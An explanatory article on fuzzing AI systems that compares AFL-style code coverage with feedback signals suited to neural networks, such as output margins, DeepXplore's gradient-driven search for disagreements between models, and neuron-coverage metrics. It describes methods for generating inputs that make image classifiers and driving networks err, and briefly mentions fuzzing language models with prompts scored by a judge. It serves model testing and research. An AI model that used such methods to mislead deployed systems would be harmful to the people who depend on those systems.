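# Fuzzing AI systems: what replaces code coverage as feedback

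## What feedback does a fuzzer use, and why does code coverage fail on a neural network?

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer tests another program by running it repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed or odd, and reporting the ones that make it fail. The name dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues wrote a "fuzz" program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Fuzzing is now routine security work. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2019) lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that use it during product development.

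Since about 2017, researchers have also fuzzed AI systems, including image classifiers, driving software and language models, as well as the libraries and compilers that models need to run. On ordinary programs, fuzzing is effective in large part because the fuzzer measures which code each input executes. A neural network executes nearly the same code whatever the input, so people who fuzz AI systems have had to find other things to measure.

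### The fuzzing loop

The tester first supplies seeds, which are ordinary inputs such as a few valid image files for a program that reads images. These go into the corpus, the store of inputs from which the fuzzer makes new ones. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus, decides how many variants to make, and produces each one by mutation, for example by flipping some bits, adding a small number to a byte, or deleting a block. It then runs the target on the variant and applies an oracle, a rule for telling failures from acceptable runs. In classic fuzzing, a run fails if the program crashes. If the run fails, the fuzzer saves the variant for the developers. If not, the fuzzer checks its feedback signal, a measurement of what happened during the run, and adds the variant to the corpus if the measurement shows something new. It discards all other variants.

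The loop repeats until time runs out. The fuzzer generates new inputs from the ones it keeps, so the corpus can drift far from the seeds. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, mention a fuzzer that produced valid JPEG images starting from a practically empty file.

Fuzzers differ in how much of the program they observe. A black-box fuzzer uses only the inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by collecting the conditions along one execution path and solving them for an input that takes a different path. Each test is well aimed but takes a lot of computation. A grey-box fuzzer adds instrumentation, which is a little extra code that records what happens inside the program. It gets only partial information but runs faster. Manès and colleagues concede that the borders are blurry and that they often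 had to classify tools by their own judgement. With AI systems, the same labels depend on access to the model. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, call their early tool for testing neural networks white-box because it reads the values inside the network and computes how they change with the input. A tester who can reach a language model only through a company's web interface is limited to black-box methods.

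### How AFL records coverage

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) is the best-known grey-box fuzzer, and most later work copies or reacts against its way of recording coverage. *Technical Details*, a document for AFL's successor AFL++, describes the mechanism, though its maintainers mark it as outdated. When the tester compiles the target, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point and gives each location a random number. When execution reaches a location, these instructions combine its number with that of the previous location using bitwise XOR, then add one to the entry at the resulting position in a table of 65,536 bytes. Each entry therefore represents a transition from one piece of code to another. The instructions then store the current number shifted by one bit, so that the transition from A to B doesn't land on the same entry as the one from B to A.

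Recording transitions between pieces of code gives more detail than recording only which pieces ran. The traces A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same five pieces, but only the second contains the transitions B to D, D to C, and C to E.

The table also holds counts, which AFL sorts into coarse buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31, 32 to 127, and 128 or more. AFL therefore ignores the change when a loop runs 48 times instead of 47, but keeps an input that makes a block run twice instead of once. It discards an input that takes a new overall path if every transition on that path has already occurred with a count in the same bucket, because otherwise almost any loop would fill the corpus with trivial variations. Two transitions can share a table entry, which makes the feedback less accurate. This affects about 7% of transitions in a program with 10,000 branches and about 30% in one with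 50,000.

A small experiment in the same document compares kinds of feedback on GNU patch, a utility that applies changes to text files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code. Feedback on blocks raised this to 855, feedback on transitions between blocks to 1,452, and feedback on transitions with bucketed counts to 1,765. Some increase is expected, since the fuzzer was rewarded for coverage. In a second run, which started from a valid file, only the full AFL scheme found a crash, and it found just one. The experiment is good evidence that such feedback helps a fuzzer explore a program, but a single crash is weak evidence that it helps find faults.

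### Why partial progress pays

Suppose a program reads two characters, checks them one after the other, and crashes only on the input "hi":

```
if the first character is "h":
    if the second character is "i":
        crash
```

Each of the two characters in "hi" has 256 possible values. A fuzzer that picks both at random produces "hi" with probability 1/256 × 1/256 = 1/65,536, so it needs about 65,500 tests on average.

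A fuzzer with coverage feedback starts from the seed "zz" and mutates it by overwriting one of the two positions, picked at random, with a random character. The chance of putting "h" in the first position is 1/2 × 1/256 = 1/512. The resulting input, "hz", doesn't crash the program, but it enters the inner block for the first time, which adds a new transition to the table, so the fuzzer keeps it. From "hz", the chance of reaching "hi" is again 1/512. The two steps take 1,024 tests on average, a sixty-fourth of the blind figure. (If the fuzzer divides its effort evenly between "zz" and "hz", the second step takes twice as long and the total is 1,536.) Without the feedback, this mutation would never find the crash, because every test would change only one character of "zz".

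With *n* conditions of this kind, the guided search needs about 256*n*² tests and the blind search 256ⁿ. For four characters, Böhme and colleagues put these figures at about 4,000 and about 4 billion. The 4,000 figure holds only if the fuzzer generates the right number of variants from each seed. If it generates a fixed 65,000 or so per seed, which is closer to what AFL does, the total rises to about 260,000, still a tiny fraction of what the blind search needs.

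This works only if the program checks its input in separate steps. If it compared the whole word in a single operation, the fuzzer would have no intermediate transition to record and would have to guess the whole word.

### Feedback and oracle

In the example, the new transition at "hz" was feedback, while the crash at "hi" was a fault for the oracle to detect. A fuzzer uses feedback to choose which inputs to build on and an oracle to decide which inputs to report. The two are easy to confuse because ordinary fuzzing gets both from the same run with little extra computation. But a fuzzer with excellent feedback and a weak oracle may trigger a fault without reporting it. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), which brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, separates the two by using one set of arrays from the network to compute coverage and another to test whether the network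 has reached the state the tester is looking for.

The oracle for a crash is trivial because, as *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) puts it, "A crash is never the right answer". But neural networks seldom crash. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign returns a label in the same format as a correct one, and nobody has labeled the new image that the fuzzer generated.

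One way around this is differential testing, in which the tester feeds the same input to two or more implementations and treats different outputs as a sign of error. McKeeman used it on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. It appealed because machine time replaced the human effort of working out expected results. The method can raise false alarms, because two compilers may differ and both be right where the C standard allows a choice. McKeeman's generator filtered out programs that broke the standard, and it printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers so that rounding would not cause a false alarm. Differential testing also misses mistakes that all the implementations share. Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks by comparing three that did the same job. If the networks label an image differently, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement alone does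 not show which.

The other way needs only one implementation. It uses a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester alters the input in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a road network. Checking that a path is the shortest is hard in a large network. But swapping the start and the destination should leave the distance unchanged, so two different distances reveal a fault even if nobody knows the true one. The relation has to hold for the task at hand, and this one may not hold if the network has one-way streets.

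For image models, the usual relations are statements such as "a slightly darker picture shows the same road". In one error reported in *DeepXplore*, a driving network correctly steered left on one image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The tester must judge how much darker still counts as "slightly", and one who goes too far will report errors on images in which a human driver could not make out the road either.

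### Why different inputs execute the same branches

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

A two-layer network can compute which of two pixels, left or right, is brighter. In the first layer, neuron A computes the left brightness minus the right, neuron B computes the right minus the left, and both apply ReLU. The second layer computes A minus B, and a positive result means "left" while a negative result means "right". For the input (3, 1), the sums in the first layer are 2 and −2, the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is 2, which means "left". For (1, 3), the sums are −2 and 2, the activations are 0 and 2, and the output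 is −2, which means "right".

The code loops over the neurons and, for each neuron, over its inputs. Each run performs four multiplications for the first layer and two for the second, in the same order, because the number of repetitions depends on the size of the weight matrices, not on the pixel values. Odena and Goodfellow make the same point about real networks. The software for these contains plenty of branches, but many of them depend on the dimensions of the matrices, which are set by the network's design before any input arrives. The two runs in the example follow the same path through the code and give opposite answers because they compute different values, which AFL's table does not record.

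ReLU is a partial exception because the input can decide which branch runs. On an ordinary processor, the function can be an "if" statement. In *Privado*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) point to one in the Torch library that overwrites a value if it is at or below the threshold. But in the example above, both runs overwrite one value and leave one alone, so the transitions and their counts match exactly. The order differs, but AFL does not keep it. In a large layer, the number of zeros would vary between inputs, but AFL counts each transition in a single byte that starts again from zero after 255, so with thousands of neurons the bucket would be close to random.

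The branches carry plenty of information about a network's input. Grover and colleagues showed this with an attack that observed only memory accesses at the ReLU layers. It identified which handwritten digit a network was processing in 97% of cases, and the category of a small colour photograph in 71%. The attack used the pattern across individual neurons, which a coverage table loses because it adds all the neurons together at one branch. This is a fair argument for recording neurons one by one. *Visor* (2020) notes that on graphics processors, the maximum operation behind ReLU can compile to a single instruction with no branch at all.

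In many recent language models, the route through the network varies more with the input. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines a token's path as the sequence of its top-ranked experts through the layers, and finds that tokens are concentrated in a small fraction of the possible paths. Routing also depends on the kind of text. In the model that *MoE-Spec* (2026) examined, eight experts received over 90% of the routing probability on code-writing tasks, but it took 24 experts to reach 90% on news summarisation. A fuzzer could record these paths much as AFL records transitions. It would have to read them from the router, because experts commonly share the same code and differ only in their weights, and the arithmetic inside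 each expert is as uniform as before.

In 2017, Pei and colleagues ran fifteen neural networks, three for each of five datasets, on ten randomly chosen test inputs each and measured two kinds of coverage. Code coverage was 100% for every network, and most reached it with a single input. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold on at least one input, ranged from 0.3% for a large image classifier to 33.1% for a small digit recogniser.

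The code coverage in this comparison counted only lines of the Python code that trained and tested the networks. That code is a thin layer that passes the computation to a compiled library, and any successful run would execute most of it. The case against measuring coverage inside that library rests on the argument from matrix sizes. The neuron coverage figures depend on the threshold, which was 0.75 after the researchers had rescaled each layer to run from 0 to 1. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random digit images brought neuron coverage close to 100%. The comparison, which used ten inputs, shows that code coverage gives a fuzzer no further feedback after the first few, but it does not show whether the uncovered neurons hide any faults.

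### What a useful signal needs

Odena and Goodfellow listed what they wanted from a replacement for code coverage. It should detect when the network is in a new state, and do so quickly, because a fuzzer needs to run many tests. It should work on many kinds of network without special engineering. Full coverage should be hard to reach. It should also reward small steps, so that an input with new coverage is a better starting point than its parent, as "hz" was in the example.

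Code coverage is fast and general, but on a neural network it stops increasing immediately. Recording every activation and counting any new combination as new coverage has the opposite problem. Nearly every input then counts as new, so the fuzzer keeps them all and the feedback doesn't help guide the search. A workable measure has to ignore differences that are too small to matter. AFL does this for loop counts by grouping them into buckets, and *TensorFuzz* does it by requiring a minimum distance between sets of activations.

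In practice, the signal should also be repeatable. Computations on graphics processors can give slightly different results for the same input, and some networks contain deliberate randomness, so an input can look new when only the noise has changed. AFL runs each new corpus entry several times to check for this. *TensorFuzz* uses what it calls the most naive approach and lets such an input into the corpus twice. The inputs also have to remain valid. Feeding static to a digit recogniser may produce new coverage, but it doesn't explore anything the developers care about, so *TensorFuzz* restricts its images to the right size and pixel range.

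Inputs that score well should also be more likely to lead to faults, because otherwise the other requirements serve no purpose. In ordinary software this connection is at least partly logical, since a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never executes. Neurons have no such direct connection to faults, because each one takes part in every run, with a higher or lower value. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and describes the link between greater coverage and more errors as the field's underlying assumption. It lists the correlation between coverage and the goals of testing among the open challenges. Testing that assumption requires controlled comparisons between fuzzers with and without the coverage signal.

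### Six signals

Researchers have tried six main kinds of signal on AI systems. Some terms in the table need defining. An API is the set of functions a library offers other programs. A tensor is an array of numbers with a data type, a number of dimensions and a size for each dimension. A deep learning compiler translates a model into fast code for a particular chip, first converting it into an internal form called the intermediate representation. A policy is a learned rule that chooses an action from the current state, and a judge is a model or classifier that scores another model's response.

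| Signal | Target | Input | What the fuzzer measures | Usual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Trained model | Images, text, feature lists | Labels, confidence scores, differences between models | Disagreement between models, or a broken metamorphic relation |
| Neuron activations | Trained model | Images, text, feature lists | Neurons above a threshold, or distance from earlier activations | Changed prediction, or an invalid number |
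| Execution of library APIs | Deep learning library | API calls with tensors and settings | Branches or lines of library code | Crash, or different results on two processors |
| Compiler paths | Deep learning compiler | Models, or programs in the intermediate representation | Branches of compiler code | Crash, or compiled results that differ from a reference |
| Simulator states | Driving system or policy | Traffic scenarios, starting states | Positions, speeds, sequences of states | Collision or other broken safety rule |
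| Responses to prompts | Language model or agent | Prompts, dialogues, tool requests | The judge's score, or features of the response | The judge, or a fixed rule, finds a violation |

Two of the rows do use code coverage, because libraries and compilers are ordinary programs with branches. An unusual tensor shape can make them run new code even when changing the values inside the tensor cannot. Code coverage fails on the learned part of an AI system, but in the software around it, the difficulty is more often producing inputs that the program accepts.

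A survey from August 2026 searched the literature from January 2015 to February 2026 and included 125 studies that fuzz AI systems. Trained models were the most common target, with 59 studies (47%), followed by libraries and frameworks with 38 (30%), compilers with 14 (11%) and complete systems with 13 (10%). One other study covered both models and systems. The earliest included study dates from 2018, so the survey's count leaves out *DeepXplore*. The busiest full year was 2025, with 29 studies.

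Coverage-guided methods appear in 52 of the 125 studies, second only to mutation, which appears in 63. Many studies use both. "Coverage" here can refer to code, neurons, layers, states or whole trajectories. Small differences between the counts mean little because the categories overlap and are hard to apply. The survey's annotator and checker initially agreed on only 144 of 208 candidate papers, and resolved the rest by rereading the papers.

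The most common oracle, used in 44 studies, was a specification, such as a safety rule or a metamorphic relation. Comparison between implementations or models came next, with 35. Only 26 studies used crashes and exceptions, the standard oracle in ordinary fuzzing, and 25 looked for unexplained changes in a model's predictions or for numerical instability.

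## Can a model's outputs guide the search for its errors?

The easiest thing to measure on a trained model is its output. An image classifier usually ends with a step called softmax, which gives each class a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The class with the highest number becomes the label, and that number is the model's confidence. A fuzzer can use these numbers without instrumenting the model, and they indicate roughly how far an input is from a wrong label, which coverage does not measure.

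### Margins between classes

Suppose a three-class classifier correctly labels a photo of a cat. A fuzzer then darkens the photo, blurs it and rotates it slightly, one change after the other.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Cat | 0.83 |
| Darkened | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | Cat | 0.48 |
| Darkened and blurred | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | Cat | 0.11 |
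| Darkened, blurred and rotated | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.07 | Dog | −0.05 |

The margin is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class. It turns negative exactly when the label becomes wrong. A fuzzer that reads only labels gets "cat" for the first two variants, discards both and returns to the seed. It finds the error only if a single mutation has the combined effect of all three. A fuzzer that reads the margin keeps each variant because the margin has fallen, just as the coverage-guided fuzzer kept "hz" on the way to "hi".

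Confidence alone is a cruder signal than the margin. In a classifier with twelve classes, an image might score 0.45 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the other eleven. The classifier is less confident about this image than about the darkened and blurred photo above, but the margin is larger, at 0.40, so the image is further from an error.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used this margin to guide a search. They mutated the latent vector, the list of numbers from which an image generator produces a picture. A small change to the vector could alter the object's style or pose. In each round, the search produced 25 images, kept the ten with the smallest margins, and combined and mutated their vectors to make new images. If the smallest margin had not shrunk, the search doubled the size of its mutations. It stopped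 at the first wrong label or after 250 rounds.

With small initial mutations on handwritten digits, the search found errors from 44 of 87 seeds with a diffusion model as the generator, but from 4 of 99 with a simpler generator. With initial mutations ten times larger, it found errors from at least about 97% of seeds for every generator and dataset. The margin guided every run, so these figures do not show how many errors an unguided search would have found.

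*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) describes a search that mutates words instead of latent vectors. It starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes edits that add another object, a description or a background, and an image generator draws each edited caption. The search runs a classifier on the pictures and keeps the caption whose picture gives the highest loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The next round adds another edit to that caption. After three rounds, the dragonfly sat on a porcelain teacup among tiny planets, with a blurred pond behind it.

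### DeepXplore's search for disagreement

To find disagreements, the DeepXplore tool of Pei and colleagues starts from an image *x* to which all the networks under test give the same label, *c*. It picks one network, *j*, at random and changes the image to increase this quantity:

```
(sum of F_k(x)[c] over every network k except j)  −  λ1 · F_j(x)[c]  +  λ2 · f_n(x)
```

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network *k* assigns to label *c*. The sum is large when the other networks keep the original label. The next term increases as network *j*'s probability for that label falls, and a larger λ1 gives this term more weight. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated. It adds neuron coverage to DeepXplore's search for disagreement, and λ2 sets the balance between the two.

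DeepXplore has access to the networks' weights, so it can compute the gradient of this quantity, or how fast the quantity changes with each pixel. In a two-pixel example, networks A and B both label the image "car" rather than "face", with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.62. DeepXplore has picked B as the network to mislead, and λ1 is 1 and λ2 is 0.1.

| | Change per unit of pixel 1 | Change per unit of pixel 2 | Weight |
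|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability for "car" | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1 |
| B's probability for "car" | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Output of the inactive neuron | 1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Whole objective | −0.3 | −0.6 | |

Both numbers in the bottom row are negative, so darkening either pixel increases the objective. DeepXplore imitates a change in lighting by altering all pixels by the same amount, and it takes the direction from the average of the gradient, here −0.45. If it lowers both pixels by 0.1, A's probability for "car" drops by 0.01 to 0.79, B's drops by 0.09 to 0.53, and the neuron's output rises by 0.1. Both networks still classify the image as "car", so DeepXplore computes a new gradient and takes another step. If the rates stayed the same, this step would lower B's probability to 0.44 and change its label to "face", and DeepXplore would save the image as a disagreement.

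Pei and colleagues ran this search from 2,000 seeds for each of their fifteen networks and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. The output terms were mainly responsible for finding them. In three runs on handwritten digits without the neuron term, DeepXplore found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements. With the neuron term at full weight, it found 776, 680 and 658, although these images differed more from their seeds.

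The search slows down or fails when the models are too similar. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit-recognition network and counted how many steps DeepXplore needed to find an input that each variant and the original classified differently. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, it took 257 steps on average. With a difference of 100 images it took 616, and with a difference of one image it had found no such input when it stopped after 1,000 steps.

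### Two versions of one model

Developers often need to compare nearly identical models to find out whether an update has broken anything. Overall accuracy can hide such damage. If an update corrects 300 errors on a test set of 10,000 images but introduces 200 new ones, accuracy still rises by one percentage point. Li, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, warn that new errors may frustrate users and drive them away from an improved model.

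DRFuzz searches for regressions, which are inputs that a model's old version labels correctly and its new version does not. According to *DiffGAN* (2024), DRFuzz mutates seed inputs using a range of rules and favours the rules that are more likely to make the two versions disagree.

A search guided by the difference between two versions of a model can favor different inputs from one guided by a falling margin. Suppose the old version gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.90 and the new version gives it 0.85. Blurring the image changes these figures to 0.88 and 0.60, while lowering its contrast instead changes them to 0.55 and 0.50. Lower contrast brings both versions closer to an error but leaves the gap between them at 0.05, whereas blurring widens it to 0.28. A search for regressions should therefore build on the blurred image, but a search based on the new version's confidence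 would prefer the low-contrast one.

The direction of the disagreement also matters, since an input that only the old version gets wrong shows an improvement. The fuzzer needs the true label to distinguish improvements from regressions. *DiffGAN*, which compares models in general and not just successive versions, doesn't need the label. Its experiments used a modified DRFuzz that kept every input on which the two models behaved differently.

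### One model and a metamorphic relation

DeepXplore needs several comparable models, which testers do not always have. *DLFuzz* (2018) works with a single network, adding noise to an image until the network changes its label. The oracle is a metamorphic relation, which holds that a little noise should not change what the picture shows. Guo and colleagues describe this comparison of a seed with its variant as the usual test for classification models.

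Whether a relation is broken is a yes-or-no result, but a fuzzer can use the size of the deviation as feedback. If a driving network steers 5 degrees left on the original image, 3 degrees left on a darker one and 4 degrees right on one darker still, the deviation grows from 2 to 9 degrees. The fuzzer can follow that growth before the deviation is large enough to count as a failure.

### Errors that models share

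A disagreement between models does not show which one is wrong, so a tester with three or more models can take a vote. Pei and colleagues used majority votes to label the images DeepXplore had found, then retrained networks on them, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right.

Mistakes that all the models share still go unreported. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But the three driving networks they tested were slightly different configurations of one Nvidia design, all trained on the same dataset.

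The results of Sivakumar and colleagues also suggest that models share many weaknesses. They selected images only for their effect on ResNet-50, an older classifier, and then tested eight stronger models of various designs. Accuracy fell for every model on all five datasets, by about 45% on average. They measured the drop against accuracy on real photographs, so the switch to synthetic images may explain part of it. Accuracy also does not show whether the models chose the same wrong label. If they chose different ones, differential testing would still catch the error.

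### Mutations that change the right answer

Most of these methods assume that a mutated image keeps the label of its seed. A falling margin doesn't show whether this assumption holds, because the margin falls both when a classifier starts to misread a 5 and when the mutations have made the 5 look like a 6, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to check images that five tools had reported as errors. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it a label from the task, and they checked separately whether that label still matched the seed's. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside an image generator, and DeepJanus bends the outlines of digits. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to test one network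 at a time. Each tool supplied 100 images per digit dataset and 20 from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped any image the two disagreed on.

| Tool | Handwritten digits: valid / label kept | House numbers: valid / label kept | ImageNet: valid / label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
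| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | Not tested |

The second figure in each cell is a share of the valid images. All the digit tests started from a 5 and all the ImageNet tests from a pizza, so the rates could differ for other classes. On house numbers, an average of 38% of valid images kept their label. Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but most had changed to a different digit. Of the 74 images on which the assessors agreed, only about six were both valid and still a 5, so the other reported "errors" were not real errors.

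Maryam and colleagues repeated the exercise with 364 assessors, and their results show that a raw count of errors can be misleading. On house numbers, the search with a diffusion model and small initial mutations reported 66 errors, of which the assessors confirmed 15 as valid images with the original label. Larger mutations raised the reported errors to 95 but reduced the confirmed ones to 4. For the simplest generator on handwritten digits, however, larger mutations increased the confirmed errors from 2 to 36.

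Keeping the generator closer to typical images helps it produce valid tests. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) pulled each latent vector part of the way towards the average one before searching for the point where the label changed. They also rejected starting images with low confidence or a small margin. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 results without the pull and 20 of 25 at the best setting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number rose from 13 to 17. The accepted digits were also more alike, with a diversity score of 0.152 instead of 0.194, so the search was narrower. With 25 images per setting, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

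Checking by hand is slow, so some testers use a second model to reject invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tried two such validators, which compress an image, reconstruct it and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time. Both accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, while people accepted 81%, because the validators were trained on digits with a pure black background. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people found meaningless. A validator of this kind also cannot detect that a 5 has become a 6, since both are valid digits. Sivakumar and colleagues check the label more directly, discarding any image in which an object detector cannot find the named object.

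### Many failures with one cause

Once a fuzzer has found one misclassified image, tiny changes to it will produce many more, all with negative margins. For this reason, Pei and colleagues themselves warned that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) therefore groups misclassified images by their visual features and how the model misclassified them, and counts each group as one fault. This count is an estimate, since the model can misclassify similar images for different reasons, but it is more informative than a raw total.

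Aghababaeyan and colleagues also object to using an inaccurate model's outputs as a guide, because those outputs are unreliable. They prefer to choose test images that differ from one another, which does not require running the model. Output-guided tools can differ considerably in how varied their inputs are. *DiffGAN* reports that one such tool, DFlare, produced significantly less varied inputs than DRFuzz or DiffGAN itself.

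### Services that return only a label

Some commercial services return a label without probabilities, so the fuzzer has no margin to follow. It can still find where the label changes if it has a gradual path between two images. Merabishvili and colleagues blend the features of one class into an image of another and use binary search to find the smallest blend that changes the label. If a half-and-half blend changes it, they try a quarter, and if a quarter doesn't, they try three-eighths. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the path, assuming the label changes only once along it. The search needs only labels, although their method uses probabilities beforehand to choose which class to blend in.

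Another option is to run the search on a different model whose probabilities are available, and send only the finished images to the service. Shared weaknesses, which undermine differential testing, help here because images that are hard for one model can also be hard for another. The images that Sivakumar and colleagues selected with ResNet-50 were also hard for models that weren't used in the search.

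### Fuzzing and gradient attacks

Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually search for errors by following gradients. A typical attack computes how the loss changes with every pixel, then shifts all the pixels in the direction that increases it, by too little for people to see. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one gradient computation gives the direction for all 150,528 values. Estimating the same gradient from outputs alone, by changing one value at a time, would take more than 150,000 runs. Practical black-box searches avoid this by sampling, and can take relatively few runs. With a diffusion model and large mutations, the search by Maryam and colleagues needed about 13 rounds of 25 images per seed to make a classifier mislabel a pizza. But a tester who has the weights and wants to increase a smooth quantity such as the loss has little reason to search without gradients.

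How realistic a gradient attack's images are depends on what the attack is allowed to change. Attacks that add invisible noise are often criticized because the noise rarely resembles anything a camera would record. DeepXplore also follows gradients, but it can limit its changes to lighting or to dark patches that imitate dirt on a lens. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) goes further with HyNeA, a tool that attaches a small network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network by gradient until the generated picture produces a chosen wrong prediction. The paper reports 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generator-based methods in a similar running time, and people rated the images as up to 90% more realistic. HyNeA also alters images differently from those methods, so the gradient may not account for the whole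 improvement.

Fuzzing remains useful when the tester has no access to the weights, or when some part of the goal has no gradient. The caption search is an example of the second case, because it changes whole phrases and because the fluency filter and object detector either accept or reject each candidate. The search only has to score finished pictures and keep the best. Gradients can still guide changes to some discrete inputs. For detectors of malicious Android apps, DeepXplore used the gradient to choose which entries to add to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, and it found a disagreement for all 2,000 seeds.

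## How are neuron activations turned into a coverage measure?

A fuzzer that checks only outputs misses most of a model's computation. Two photos can both be labeled "cat" with the same confidence but produce quite different activations in the earlier layers, and a metric based on activations can treat the second photo as new. Deciding what counts as new is difficult because activations are decimal numbers and seldom repeat exactly. Early metrics divide each neuron's range into intervals and count the intervals that the tests have reached. Later ones measure the distance between whole sets of activations, or how widely the activations spread.

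### Counting neurons and sections

Pei and colleagues introduced the oldest of these metrics, neuron coverage, which records only whether each neuron's output has ever exceeded a threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed several finer metrics in *DeepGauge*. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They treat outputs within that range as the neuron's ordinary behaviour and outputs outside it as corner cases.

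In the following formulas, T is the set of test inputs, N is the number of neurons and t is the threshold. "Above" is the number of neurons whose activation rises above its training range on at least one input in T, and "below" is the number whose activation drops under that range on at least one input.

```
Neuron coverage            = (neurons with an output above t on some input in T) / N
k-multisection coverage    = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × N)
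Boundary coverage          = (above + below) / (2 × N)
Strong-activation coverage = above / N
Top-k coverage             = (neurons among the k highest in their layer on some input in T) / N
```

For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. An output inside a section covers it.

Take a layer of four neurons, a threshold of 1 and four sections per neuron. The tester runs three inputs, A, B and C.

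| Neuron | Training range | A | B | C | Ever above 1? | Sections reached | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Yes | 1st, 3rd | Never |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | Yes | 2nd, 4th | Above, on B |
| 3 | −2 to 2 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.5 | No | 1st, 2nd | Below, on B |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Yes | 1st, 3rd, 4th | Never |

Three of the four neurons exceed the threshold, so neuron coverage is 75%. The inputs reach 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 of the 16 sections, so k-multisection coverage is 56%. Boundary coverage is 2/8, or 25%, because neuron 2 goes above its range and neuron 3 falls below its range. Strong-activation coverage is also 25%, because it counts only neuron 2. Top-1 coverage is 50%, because neuron 2 has the highest output on A and neuron 4 has the highest output on B and C.

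The coverage metric affects which inputs a fuzzer keeps. Suppose A is the seed and the fuzzer then generates B and C. With neuron coverage as feedback, the fuzzer keeps B because it takes neuron 1 above the threshold for the first time, and discards C. With k-multisection coverage, it keeps both, because C reaches three new sections.

### Scores that depend on the settings

The results vary greatly with the threshold and the number of sections, which the tester has to choose. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on several networks, including LeNet-1 (a small digit recogniser) and ResNet20 (a classifier of small colour photographs).

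| Metric | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 99% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 14% |
| k-multisection coverage, 10 sections | 95% | 99% |
| k-multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | 60% | 71% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% |

Differences of this size may explain why some researchers found neuron coverage close to 100% with 25 random digits, while Pei and colleagues reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks with all 10,000 test digits. A fuzzer needs coverage to rise as it finds new inputs, so the measure can't guide the search if the seeds already cover every neuron or if mutations hardly ever cover a new one.

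Boundary coverage often cannot reach 100%. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so if its lowest training output was zero, no input can take it below its training range.

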